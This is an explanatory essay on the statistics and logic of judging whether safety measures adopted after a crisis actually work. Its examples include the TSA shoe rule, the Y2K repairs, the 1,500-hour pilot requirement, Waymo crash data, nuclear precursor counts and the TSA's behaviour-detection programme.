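# Judging whether security and safety measures adopted after a crisis work

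## Why it is hard to tell whether a safety measure works

It is hard to tell whether a safety measure adopted after a disaster, an attack or a near-disaster works, because success means that another one does not happen. One example is the rule that made airline passengers in the United States take off their shoes. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to ignite explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, but he struggled to light the fuse, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens air passengers, first asked travellers to remove their shoes voluntarily, made removal compulsory in 2006 and dropped the requirement in July 2025 (Yamat, 2026, *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here's how terrorist attacks transformed airport security*). No published figure shows what the rule prevented. When a reporter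 for the Portland Mercury (2009) asked, a TSA spokesman said that screeners had found "banned items" in shoes, but he would not say which items or how many because he thought the information could help smugglers.

### Outputs, outcomes and what would have happened anyway

An output is what a measure visibly produces, such as the banned items that screeners found in shoes. An outcome is the harm the measure exists to prevent, such as deaths on board aircraft. Outputs are much easier to count, but a count can mislead when related figures are missing. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives the example of a government that announces how many people it stopped from travelling to fight in foreign conflicts, but not how many got through. Without knowing how many got through, nobody can tell whether the number stopped is good.

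Some evidence shows what a measure can detect rather than its outputs or outcomes. In *Remarks By Assistant Secretary For TSA Kip Hawley On X-ray Shoe Screening*, Hawley (2006), then head of the TSA, presented X-ray images of a mock-up of Reid's shoe, in which simulated explosives appeared as dark orange spots. The images show that an alert screener can find such a device, but not how many people would have tried to bring one.

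That missing quantity is part of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure. For the shoe rule, the counterfactual is the number of shoe bombs that would have reached aircraft from American checkpoints between 2006 and 2025 if passengers had kept their shoes on. A measure's effect is the harm in the counterfactual minus the harm that occurred. Only the harm that occurred is on record, so every claim that a measure works includes an estimate of the counterfactual, even if it is unstated. That estimate usually starts with the base rate, which is how often the harm happened, or would happen, without the measure. A town that flooded four times in the forty years before it built a wall had a base rate of one flood a decade.

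Deterrence prevents harm by discouraging would-be attackers from trying. A man who reads about locked cockpit doors and drops his plan to hijack a plane does not appear in any count of seizures or arrests. A measure that deterred every attacker would therefore produce no seizures or arrests, just like a measure against an attack nobody had planned. In *The shoes finally come off TSA’s ‘security theater’* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025), Bruce Schneier, the security analyst who coined the phrase "security theater", said the number of terrorists the TSA had caught or deterred was "Probably zero." He may be right, but his figure for deterrence is a guess, as any larger figure would be.

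Displacement is harm that moves to another target, method or place when a measure blocks the original one, as when burglars leave a street with new alarms and rob the next street instead. A measure can therefore stop all the harm it targets without reducing the total. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to detonate plastic explosives in his underwear on a flight to Detroit. The metal detectors then in use could not find them. A switch from shoes to underwear is consistent with displacement, but it is weak evidence because the plotters might have chosen underwear whatever the rule on shoes. Only knowledge of their planning could show whether the rule influenced their choice.

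Researchers have not agreed on what counts as success. *Countering Terrorism*, a Brookings Institution book, describes conceptions of success that have varied considerably since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sobol and Moncrieff (2023), in *Evidence of Counterterrorism Effectiveness in Theory and Practice*, blame the field's slow progress on unclear definitions of effectiveness and different beliefs about how much evidence is enough. The shoe rule had this problem from its first week. In its press release, TSA (2006) justified compulsory removal as a way to make screening more efficient and less confusing for travellers, but two days later Hawley presented it as a way to find bombs, and a rule with both aims can achieve one without the other.

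### Rare harm, bundled measures and no comparison group

Governments and companies that act after a crisis usually have none of the advantages a school district has in judging a new way of teaching reading. The district has thousands of test scores, can change one thing at a time, can leave some schools as they are for comparison, and can start in an ordinary year.

Disasters are rare, which leaves few cases for judging whether a measure prevents them. The Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue at the University of Maryland, held nearly 157,000 attacks from 1970 onwards when *Countering Terrorism* drew on it, but attacks with mass casualties are exceedingly rare. A road authority can look at hundreds of crashes a year to see whether a new speed limit has reduced them. An official responsible for preventing hijackings may see one in a decade, or none, and a single additional attack would change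 the conclusion about whether security measures work. *Countering Terrorism* argues for studying failed and foiled plots as well, because most attempts fail or are foiled and completed attacks alone give an incomplete picture. This provides more cases, but foiled plots are harder to study, and it is often difficult to tell how close a plot came to working. Reid and Abdulmutallab both got their bombs on board, and the bombs failed for reasons that had little to do with screening.

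Measures are also adopted together, which makes their effects hard to separate. After 11 September the Federal Aviation Administration limited airport gates to ticketed passengers and banned knives and box cutters from cabin bags. A law of November 2001 then created the TSA and required reinforced cockpit doors, more armed marshals on flights and explosives screening for all checked luggage. Schneier points out that passengers also now fight back, as they did against Reid. If hijackings become rarer after all this, nobody can tell from the number of hijackings whether the doors, the passengers, the screening or some combination caused the drop. The TSA made shoe removal compulsory in the same week of August 2006 in which it banned liquids from cabins, after British authorities disrupted a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners with explosives in drink bottles. Reid's attempt was therefore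 only part of the reason for the compulsory shoe rule, and nobody can separate the rule's effect from that of the liquids ban by looking at the years that followed.

Officials often defend security measures as a package. Sheldon Jacobson, a University of Illinois professor whose research contributed to the TSA's fast lane for vetted travellers, told Yamat that any one layer of security can fail but the layers together make a very resilient system. Layering is a sensible way to design protection, but it makes evaluation harder because, where layers overlap, removing a useful one may cause no visible harm for years and adding a useless one will look equally harmless.

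There is also usually no comparison group. Medical researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and not others. The 2001 law covered the whole country at once, and legislators would not have agreed to leave half the fleet with weak cockpit doors to gather evidence. Other countries can serve as a rough substitute. Yossi Sheffi, an expert on risk analysis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed in the Daily Herald's *Shoe-removal requirement at airports to be phased out* that passengers in Israel, Amsterdam and London kept their shoes on, and that nobody anywhere had attempted another shoe bombing since Reid's. Reid had boarded in Paris, where a rule for American checkpoints would not have applied. The comparison is evidence against the shoe-removal rule, but it is not decisive, because those airports differ from American ones in their other precautions and perhaps in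 how much attackers want to strike their departing flights.

The remaining obstacle is the timing of the measure. A more ordinary result usually follows an extreme one, because chance helped produce the extreme and is unlikely to do so again right away. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a road junction that averages four crashes a year happens to have nine, and the council then puts up a warning sign, crashes will probably fall the next year even if no driver reads the sign.

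A few years without an attack after a government adopts a security measure may have little to do with the measure. Suppose that attacks of some kind occur independently of one another, once in five years on average. The expected number in three years is 0.6, and the probability of no attack is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. A government that did nothing after an attack would therefore have a better than even chance of three years without another. Real attacks do not follow a steady average, because attackers learn and their organisations grow and collapse, so the calculation is only an illustration.

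How much credit a safety measure deserves for a quiet period after a crisis depends on what the crisis showed about how often such events happen. *Countering Terrorism* describes the US government as responding to the 11 September attacks as though they were the beginning of a trend. The book considers them an extremely rare event and doubts that democratic governments can treat such events as outliers. People who expected a series of similar attacks will see the years without one as a large achievement, while people who think the attacks were an outlier will see roughly what would have happened anyway. Both groups are looking at the same record, which includes enough serious violence, such as the Madrid train bombings and the 2006 plot, to show that the threat had not gone away.

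### Two opposite errors

One mistake is to credit a useless measure because no attack followed. In 2011 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, said that more than 5.5 billion people had travelled since Richard Reid's attempted shoe bombing in December 2001 and that "there have been no shoe bombs because we have people take their shoes off". But shoe removal became compulsory only in August 2006. His count therefore included more than four years of voluntary removal and random checks, which also passed without another shoe bomb, and this weakens his claim. A columnist in the American magazine *Reason* compared his reasoning to a *Sesame Street* sketch in which Ernie keeps a banana in his ear to ward off alligators and takes the absence of alligators as proof that it works.

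The opposite mistake is to scrap a useful measure because nothing happened. After a flood wall has kept a town dry for thirty years, residents may decide that the river was never dangerous and the wall was a waste of money. The better a measure works, the less necessary it looks, which people often call the prevention paradox. (Epidemiologists use the phrase in an older sense, for a measure that greatly benefits a population but offers little to each person in it.) It is an open question whether the TSA made this mistake in 2025, because CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that covert testers later doubted that the agency's scanners could find threats in shoes.

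The repair of computers before the year 2000 is the standard example of a dispute over the prevention paradox. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, estimates that governments and companies spent about US$300 billion worldwide on preparation. The date passed with only minor problems. The United States had spent about $100 billion, and its Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the effort was justified. The Australian economist Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the worldwide spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected.

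Critics of the Y2K repairs rely mainly on evidence from countries that did little. According to Quiggin's *Y2K*, the dominant view before 1 January 2000 was that large organisations in the English-speaking world had mostly fixed the problem and that results elsewhere would be dire. Governments advised their citizens against travel to Italy and Russia and withdrew some embassy staff. The dire results did not occur. This is better evidence than a quiet period alone, because these countries were a rough comparison group and a widely held forecast about them was wrong.

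The less prepared countries were an imperfect comparison group, however. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that they depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* objects that the £1.6 million often quoted as Italy's spending covered only the running costs of a national co-ordinating body. The Senate committee admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising" and suggested that late starters had repaired more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, partly by learning from the countries that went first. If so, spending in the United States helped to protect the countries that critics say managed without such spending. The count of failures is also unreliable, because 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although news services had reported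 incidents in many of them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of counterfactual. The committee compared the repairs with doing nothing and judged the decision by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. Quiggin compares them with "fix on failure", which means waiting for systems to break and then repairing them, and he judges with hindsight. Because they are answering different questions, they can both be right. On the size of the threat, the committee's own findings partly support the critics. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips (processors built into other equipment) to fail. Testing at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower, so some of the money went on a danger that hardly existed. The repairs to payment systems and other large databases may still have been needed, and the uneventful night of 31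 December 1999 does not show whether they were.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a measure, so analysts rely on indirect evidence. They look at the length of quiet periods and the number of seizures and arrests, and they compare harm before and after a measure or between countries. They also use covert tests, in which authorised testers try to defeat a measure without the staff knowing, and calculate how much harm a measure would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Companies that build AI systems replay recordings of past incidents to see whether a new safeguard would have raised an alarm. Outside reviewers, where they have access, check what agencies and companies report about themselves.

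## How long a period without disaster must last to count as evidence

A quiet period is evidence for a measure only if it has lasted longer than luck would easily explain. How long that takes depends on the base rate. Statisticians usually calculate the chance of a quiet period with the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If a country suffers r attacks a year on average, it should expect r × n attacks in n years, and the probability of none is e^(−rn). The 55% chance of three quiet years in the earlier illustration came from this formula, with a base rate of one attack in five years (r = 0.2).

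### The rule of three

The formula can also be used to find which yearly rates are consistent with a quiet period. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so r is about 3/n. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty periods of n years would pass without an event. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the yearly rate the rule of three. At this standard, ten quiet years rule out an average of more than three attacks a decade, but not an average of two.

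Doctors use the same rule, counting patients instead of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can claim only that the risk is probably below 3%.

Now suppose a country has suffered one attack every five years on average, everybody knows this rate exactly, and the government adopts a new measure. The absence of attacks becomes statistically significant after 15 years, when 3/n falls to 0.2. Without the measure, the country would expect three attacks in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be just under 5%.

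The bound is the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, and officials who treat it as an estimate of the actual rate will misjudge safeguards. If one safeguard has gone five years without a failure and another has gone thirty, their upper bounds are 0.6 and 0.1 failures a year. The newer one looks six times worse, even though neither has failed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the use of the rule to compare interventions, partly because combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information instead.

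### Measures that only reduce the rate

Fifteen quiet years are a fair test of a measure that stops every attack, but many useful measures would only make attacks rarer. If a measure halves the rate from one attack in five years to one in ten, the chance of 15 years without an attack is 22%. An official who waits for 15 quiet years will therefore miss the benefit nearly four times in five. The official could instead count the attacks that still happen and check whether there are fewer than expected without the measure.

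A country that averages one attack every five years would need about a century to detect, with reasonable reliability, that a measure had halved the rate. Over that century it would expect 20 attacks if the measure did nothing and 10 if it halved the rate. Suppose analysts agree in advance to call the measure effective if they count 12 attacks or fewer. If the measure does nothing, they have about a 4% chance of wrongly calling it effective. If it halves the rate, they have about a 79% chance of detecting this, so they would miss the effect about one time in five. The chance of detecting an effect that exists is called the power of the test.

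Officials cannot wait for a conclusive record, so they have to act on weaker evidence. Bayes' theorem shows how much that evidence should change their beliefs. Suppose disasters happened once every five years on average before a measure was adopted, and an official thinks it equally likely that the measure halves that rate or does nothing. The probability of five years without a disaster is 37% if the measure does nothing and 61% if it halves the rate. Five quiet years are therefore 1.65 times as likely if the measure halves the rate, so the odds that it does move from 1:1 to 1.65:1, and the official's belief rises from 50% to about 62%.

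| Years without an attack | Chance of this if the measure does nothing | Chance if it halves the rate | Belief in the halving, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 61% | 62% |
| 10 | 14% | 37% | 73% |
| 15 | 5% | 22% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |

A single attack halves the odds that the measure works, because attacks are half as frequent if it does. One attack in the first five years would take the official from 50% to 45%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who gave the measure a 10% chance would reach only 15% after five years without an attack. Only evidence from outside the record could bring the sceptic's and the official's estimates together.

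### Uncertain rates, changing threats and very large events

These figures assume that the base rate is known, but it is always an estimate. If the country's estimate of one attack in five years comes from four attacks in the previous twenty, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about one attack in two years to one in eighteen. To allow for this, an analyst can calculate the probability that all four attacks would fall before the measure if it changed nothing. With twenty years before the measure and n years after it, that probability is (20/(20 + n))⁴, which first drops below 5% when n reaches 23. The required quiet period is therefore 23 years, compared with 15 if the rate were known.

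The quiet period must be longer still because an attack prompted the measure, so the years before it were bound to include at least one. If the analyst leaves out that attack, three remain, and the quiet period must last 35 years. Disagreement about mass shootings in Australia after its 1996 gun law comes partly from choices of this kind.

The threat can also change. If the attack rate halves because the group behind the attacks collapses, the record will look the same as if a security measure had halved it. Conversely, if a measure halves attackers' success rate while the number of attackers doubles, the number of successful attacks will stay the same, and the public will conclude that the measure failed.

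Very large attacks make it harder to judge a measure by deaths than by the number of attacks. Suppose that twenty attacks happen per century on average, and that one in twenty kills 3,000 people while the others kill ten each. In a century with one large attack and nineteen small ones, 3,190 people die, 94% of them in the large attack. Large attacks come once a century on average, so a given century has a 37% chance of having none. Total deaths could therefore fall by more than 90% from one century to the next by luck alone. By the rule of three, it would take 300 years without a large attack to count as evidence that a measure against them works.

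### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

A long quiet period followed the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, which killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Investigators found that inadequate pilot training contributed, according to *Strong Pilot Training Standards Keep Our Skies Safe*, published by the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. In 2010 Congress passed a law that requires an airline's first officers, or second pilots, to hold a certificate that normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. The old minimum was 250 hours. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, lists lower minimums of 750 hours for pilots with military training, 1,000 for those with a bachelor's degree in aviation and 1,250 for those with an associate's degree.

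The union credits the law with a large fall in airline deaths. ALPA (2026) compares the record since the law with the nearly 1,100 deaths in the twenty years before it, and ALPA's *Training Requirements Keep Our Skies Safe* puts the fall at 99.8%. Canoll (2018), then the union's president, told a House committee that US passenger airlines had gone more than nine years without a passenger death in an accident, while the rest of the world had 81 fatal passenger accidents.

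Canoll's nine years began in February 2009, and almost half of them had passed before the hours requirement for first officers took effect on 15 July 2013. Reason found the same fault in a union chart that splits the record at 2010, when Congress passed the law. Even so, some of the law's other provisions, or airlines' preparations for it, could have had an earlier effect. The minimum would not have kept Colgan's first officer out of the cockpit, because she had logged 2,244 hours, as Aviation Week's *ALPA Misleads On Safety, And It’s Hurting US Small Community Service* points out.

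Luck is unlikely to explain the whole quiet period. If large crashes had happened on average once every two years, a rate chosen only for illustration, the chance of none between July 2013 and the end of 2024 would be about 0.3%. American flying almost certainly became safer. At the same rate, the chance of no large crash between the Colgan crash and July 2013 would be about 11%, which is weak evidence that the improvement began before the rule. The record cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. The Regional Airline Association attributes the improvement to safety measures that accumulated steadily across the industry.

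The association also quotes the Federal Aviation Administration as "unable to find a quantifiable relationship" between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents, and so finding no benefit from it. This is a better argument than the union's chart, but it has a similar weakness, because a review of a small number of crashes could easily miss a modest benefit. Both sides also have money at stake. Regional airlines want a larger supply of new pilots, and the union accuses them of trying to cut costs, while a high entry requirement makes the union's own members scarcer.

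The quiet period ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. The *2025 Annual Report to Congress* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, covers the collision. A minimum number of hours for first officers does not keep a helicopter out of an airliner's path, so the collision is not evidence against the rule. For the same reason, years without a midair collision are not evidence for it. A fair test would include only the kinds of accident that more experience might prevent, both before and after 2013.

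In later testimony, ALPA acknowledged one passenger death since 2009 and said that none since the law was due to "pilot error". The union still compared this with about 1,100 deaths from accidents of every kind in the twenty years before, so it limited its claim to pilot error for only one of the two periods.

Its comparison with other countries is also too broad. According to Aviation Week, almost all other aviation authorities, including those of Canada and the European Union, require around 250 hours. Canada and the EU are a better comparison than the whole world, because a world total includes countries whose airlines and regulators differ from American ones in many other ways.

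A study of pilots' training results could show more than a count of crashes. Because of exceptions in the law, airlines hire some first officers with 750 or 1,000 hours and others with 1,500, and all of them must complete training and flight checks. Researchers could compare how often each group fails a check or needs extra training. The groups differ in other ways, since military pilots have had selective and expensive instruction, but the comparison would draw on thousands of results instead of a handful of disasters. The public dispute has centred on accident totals, and Flying's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training* observes that nobody has backed the claims for the rule with data that prove them.

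### Driverless cars and large exposure

In the Poisson calculations, a period without events becomes statistically significant once three events were expected, however long that takes. Increasing exposure, meaning the number of years, flights or miles in which the harm could occur, can therefore shorten the wait. A government cannot do this with terrorist attacks, but a company that tests cars can drive more miles.

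In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did have fatal crashes, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths.

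Showing that the cars were safer than human drivers would take even longer. To detect a death rate 20% below the human one, with 95% confidence and 80% power, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. To detect a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock considered these figures optimistic because they had treated the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely through better vehicle design, and it could keep falling. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars to the public.

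Ten years later, Waymo has a record on that scale. Its taxis, which operate in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure means about three such crashes instead of the roughly 58 expected at the human rate, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

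Waymo could reach a clear result because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and the reduction is far larger than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example. The company says it still has too few miles for a statistical test on deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had just under three deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would fall slightly short of statistical significance.

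These are the company's own comparisons, although it publishes the underlying data and bases its methods on peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made a separate assessment. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The overall reduction was 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars did 4% worse than people.

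The institute's work also shows that the base rate remains a problem even with many miles of driving. People fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies must report even minor ones. The researchers therefore had to judge which of 736 driverless-car crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they kept 22%. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their mileage. Waymo's total also covers many versions of its software. Analyzing each version separately would be more informative about the cars now on the road, but would have less statistical power.

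Waymo announced on 24 September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The figure is the estimated number of crashes that would otherwise have happened minus the number that did, assuming that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person. This is a reasonable estimate, but no one can identify the people who avoided injury.

### Counting near misses

The other approach is to count near misses, events that could have become disasters. These are more common than disasters, so a trend can appear in years instead of centuries. By the rule of three, a decade without a reactor meltdown would only rule out an average of more than three meltdowns a decade, which is far too loose a standard for nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most developed programmes for counting near misses.

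The programme calls a near miss a precursor. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the programme's staff review every event report that plant operators must file and use computer models of each plant to estimate how close the event came to damaging the reactor core. If a plant loses its outside electricity supply, for example, diesel generators must power the pumps that cool the reactor, and the staff estimate the chance that the remaining equipment would also have failed. They generally count an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as an important precursor if at least one in ten thousand. When one of the South Texas reactors lost outside power in July 2024, they estimated the chance at four in a million.

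Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. Hunter finds no statistically significant trend in the overall rate and reads the absence of a rising trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective. That conclusion goes too far, because the rate could also stay flat if oversight made no difference to plants whose operators would be careful anyway. The NRC has since released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

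A real change can also fail to show up as a significant trend. In the last three years of the period, 16 precursors involved failed diesel generators, which equals the highest three-year total in the programme's history, yet the ten-year trend for such precursors was not significant. Risk can also change while the count of precursors stays steady, because a few very large events can account for most of it. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total estimated risk. One more event of that size would change the decade's risk far more than a dozen ordinary ones.

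Near misses are a good guide to disasters when they are early steps in the same sequence of events. This is often true at nuclear plants, where engineers know most of the steps between a lost power line and a damaged core and can test each pump and generator often enough to learn how frequently it fails. They can then estimate how likely a near miss was to end in core damage. The estimate depends on their model of how accidents develop, however, and an accident that begins in a way they did not foresee may have no near misses in their count.

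Near misses are a poor guide when common minor events have different causes from rare severe ones. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A measure that prevented only low-speed bumps could sharply reduce the number of crashes but save very few lives. Waymo's strong record on injuries is therefore not enough to establish how well its cars prevent deaths. The company has tried to address this by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

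Near misses are harder to interpret for terrorist attacks than for equipment failures, because attackers can learn from them. After a fuse fails to light, as Richard Reid's did, a terrorist group may change its method, so the failed attempt no longer shows how likely the next one is to succeed. A fall in the number of failed plots can mean that fewer people are trying, or that more of them are escaping notice until they succeed.

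Counts of near misses also depend on what people have to report. Until the federal reporting order changed in 2025, operators of driverless cars had to file a report when a car scraped its underside entering a parking lot. After that, the number of reported crashes could fall even if the cars drove exactly as before.

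## Counting seizures, arrests and accident-free days

Most agencies report outputs, such as guns seized, suspects arrested or days worked without an injury, rather than judging their measures by long quiet periods or near misses. Staff usually record these outputs anyway, so counting them takes little extra work, and new figures are ready every month. An agency that finds anything also has something to announce. When the TSA's screeners found 6,737 guns at airport checkpoints in 2023, TSA (2024) announced that this beat the previous year's record of 6,542. When the total fell to 6,678 in 2024, TSA (2025) mentioned the fall alongside its campaign to teach travellers how to pack guns. The public could take the rise as a sign of vigilance and the fall as a sign that the campaign had worked.

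### Attempts and detection rates

If people try to bring A prohibited items through screening and screeners detect a share d of them, the screeners seize A × d items and miss A × (1 − d). An agency that knows only its seizures cannot work out A or d.

The same number of seizures can go with very different levels of safety. Suppose people try to carry 10,000 guns through checkpoints and screeners detect half of them, so they seize 5,000 and miss 5,000. If better equipment then raises the detection rate to 80%, and this deters enough people that only 6,250 guns arrive, screeners again seize 5,000 but miss only 1,250, a quarter as many as before.

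American screeners missed about 350 guns in 2024 if they detected 95% of those that reached them, and about 127,000 if they detected 5%. The lower rate is close to what covert testers reportedly found in 2015, but those testers were hiding their mock weapons and explosives, and many passengers with guns are not hiding anything. In *Aviation Security* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, TSA officials acknowledged that people often carry prohibited items by accident. They were not speaking of guns in particular, but a handgun left in a backpack after a trip is one example. A forgotten gun is probably easier to see on an X-ray screen than a disguised one, so screeners could detect nearly all the forgotten guns and still miss most of the concealed ones.

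Keeping a loaded gun out of an aircraft cabin is useful even if its owner forgot it, since it could go off or fall into the wrong hands. But a total made up mostly of forgotten guns mainly measures travellers' carelessness. An annual total also counts every find the same way, even when two of them are connected. TSA officials told GAO about a passenger who tried to board with a handgun at two airports within two weeks. Screeners found the gun both times, and the authorities let the passenger go after an explanation that seemed credible. An officer went to the passenger's home and made an arrest only after intelligence analysts saw the two reports together.

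The count also depends on how many people fly. Screeners at the three main airports serving Baltimore and Washington found 60 guns in 2019 and 30 in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, according to TSA (2025). They found 117 in 2024, up from 105 in 2023, although the national total fell.

Dividing by the number of passengers removes part of this effect. Wood (2025), in *TSA Discovers Stunning Number of Firearms in 2024*, gives a rate of 7.4 guns per million travellers, with 904 million travellers screened. The rate appears to have fallen, because TSA (2024) reported about 6% more passengers in the first nine months of 2024 than a year earlier, and slightly fewer guns. Travellers may have become more careful, but if they had brought guns at the same rate as before, a drop in the detection rate from 80% to about 75% would have produced the same result. The rate per passenger can't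 distinguish between these explanations.

### The American behaviour-detection programme

The TSA spent more than a decade on a programme that it could describe only by its outputs. Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) began with a test at Boston's Logan airport in 2003 and drew partly on the methods of the Israeli airline El Al. According to the TSA's strategic plan, it was meant to find people who intended to do harm or had connections to terrorist networks.

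The TSA trained its officers to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, each worth a number of points. Officers watched people queuing at checkpoints, usually for less than 30 seconds each. If a passenger's points passed a threshold, the officers searched the passenger and any bags and asked casual questions. This took about 13 minutes on average. If the points passed a higher threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged passport, they called the police. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, and the TSA had spent about $900 million on it since 2007, according to the GAO audit *Aviation Security* (2013).

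The TSA expanded SPOT without first finding out whether it worked. It judged its early trials in Boston, Providence and Portland, Maine, successful because the airports had easily fitted the programme into their routines. In Providence, officers had also identified two people carrying illegal drugs. GAO objected that nobody had compared these results with what officers would have found by searching passengers at random. A search of enough passengers will always turn up some drugs and false documents, so the finds alone were not evidence that the officers were good at choosing whom to search.

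Once the programme was running, the TSA tracked how many passengers its officers referred for searches, how many they passed to the police and how many the police arrested. GAO analysed these records for two periods.

| | May 2004 to August 2008, all SPOT airports | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers referred for a search | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Passengers referred to the police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
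| Arrests | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of police referrals | 8% | 4% |

Between the two periods, the share of searches that led to a police referral rose from 9% to 14%, while the share of referrals that ended in an arrest fell by half. The comparison is rough because the periods cover different sets of airports. Even an exact comparison would be hard to interpret, because officers may have become worse at choosing whom to report or quicker to call for help, or the police may have lost interest in minor offences.

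The reasons for the arrests had little to do with the programme's purpose. Of the 1,083 people arrested in the earlier period, 427 (39%) were in the country illegally. Another 209 had outstanding warrants, 166 had fraudulent documents and 125 had suspected drugs. TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any case, and told GAO they did not know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

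The officers may still have been able to recognise a terrorist, because perhaps none of the roughly 2 billion passengers who boarded at SPOT airports in the period was on the way to attack an aircraft. However, GAO found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had passed through eight of these airports at least 23 times. One left Minneapolis in December 2007 to join militants in Somalia. Another left Newark in August 2008 for training in Pakistan and later pleaded guilty to supporting Al-Qaeda in connection with a planned attack on the New York subway. GAO suggested that the TSA check airport video of such people for the signs its officers were looking for. That would have been a better test than counting arrests, although people travelling to a training camp may be calmer than someone carrying a bomb.

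A TSA official also told GAO that the agency used the number of SPOT staff as one performance measure because extra staff would add to security. By that measure, hiring more people would count as better performance.

### Comparing behaviour detection with random searches

After 2007 the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, paid a contractor to compare SPOT with random selection. From December 2009 to October 2010, officers at 43 airports searched 71,589 passengers chosen at random and 23,265 chosen under SPOT for their behaviour. The contractor reported in 2011 that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on how the study defined "high-risk". The department treated this as evidence that the programme worked.

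The study had a comparison group, which the earlier counts lacked, but it scored both methods by stand-ins for the outcome. A passenger counted as high-risk for having fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or for being arrested. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had already concluded in 2008 that studies of behaviour detection wrongly counted finding drug smugglers and people with warrants as success in finding terrorists. A trained attacker may feel none of the nervousness that a person with a forged passport might feel.

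The comparison also unfairly favoured SPOT. Passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour began the search with enough points to have passed the first threshold, while those chosen at random began with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the SPOT group started closer to a police referral, and nobody could be arrested without one. The officers also knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully.

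The timing and the random selection also had problems. Officers collected 61% of the random sample between July and September 2010, but only 33% of the SPOT sample, so any seasonal difference in passengers could have distorted the result. At one airport, officers made up the random numbers themselves, calling out a number such as "seven" and searching the seventh passenger. Some airports left out types of passenger whom local officials thought it unreasonable to search. This may have made SPOT look worse by comparison, because GAO thought the excluded passengers were potentially lower-risk, and leaving them out would make random searches look more productive.

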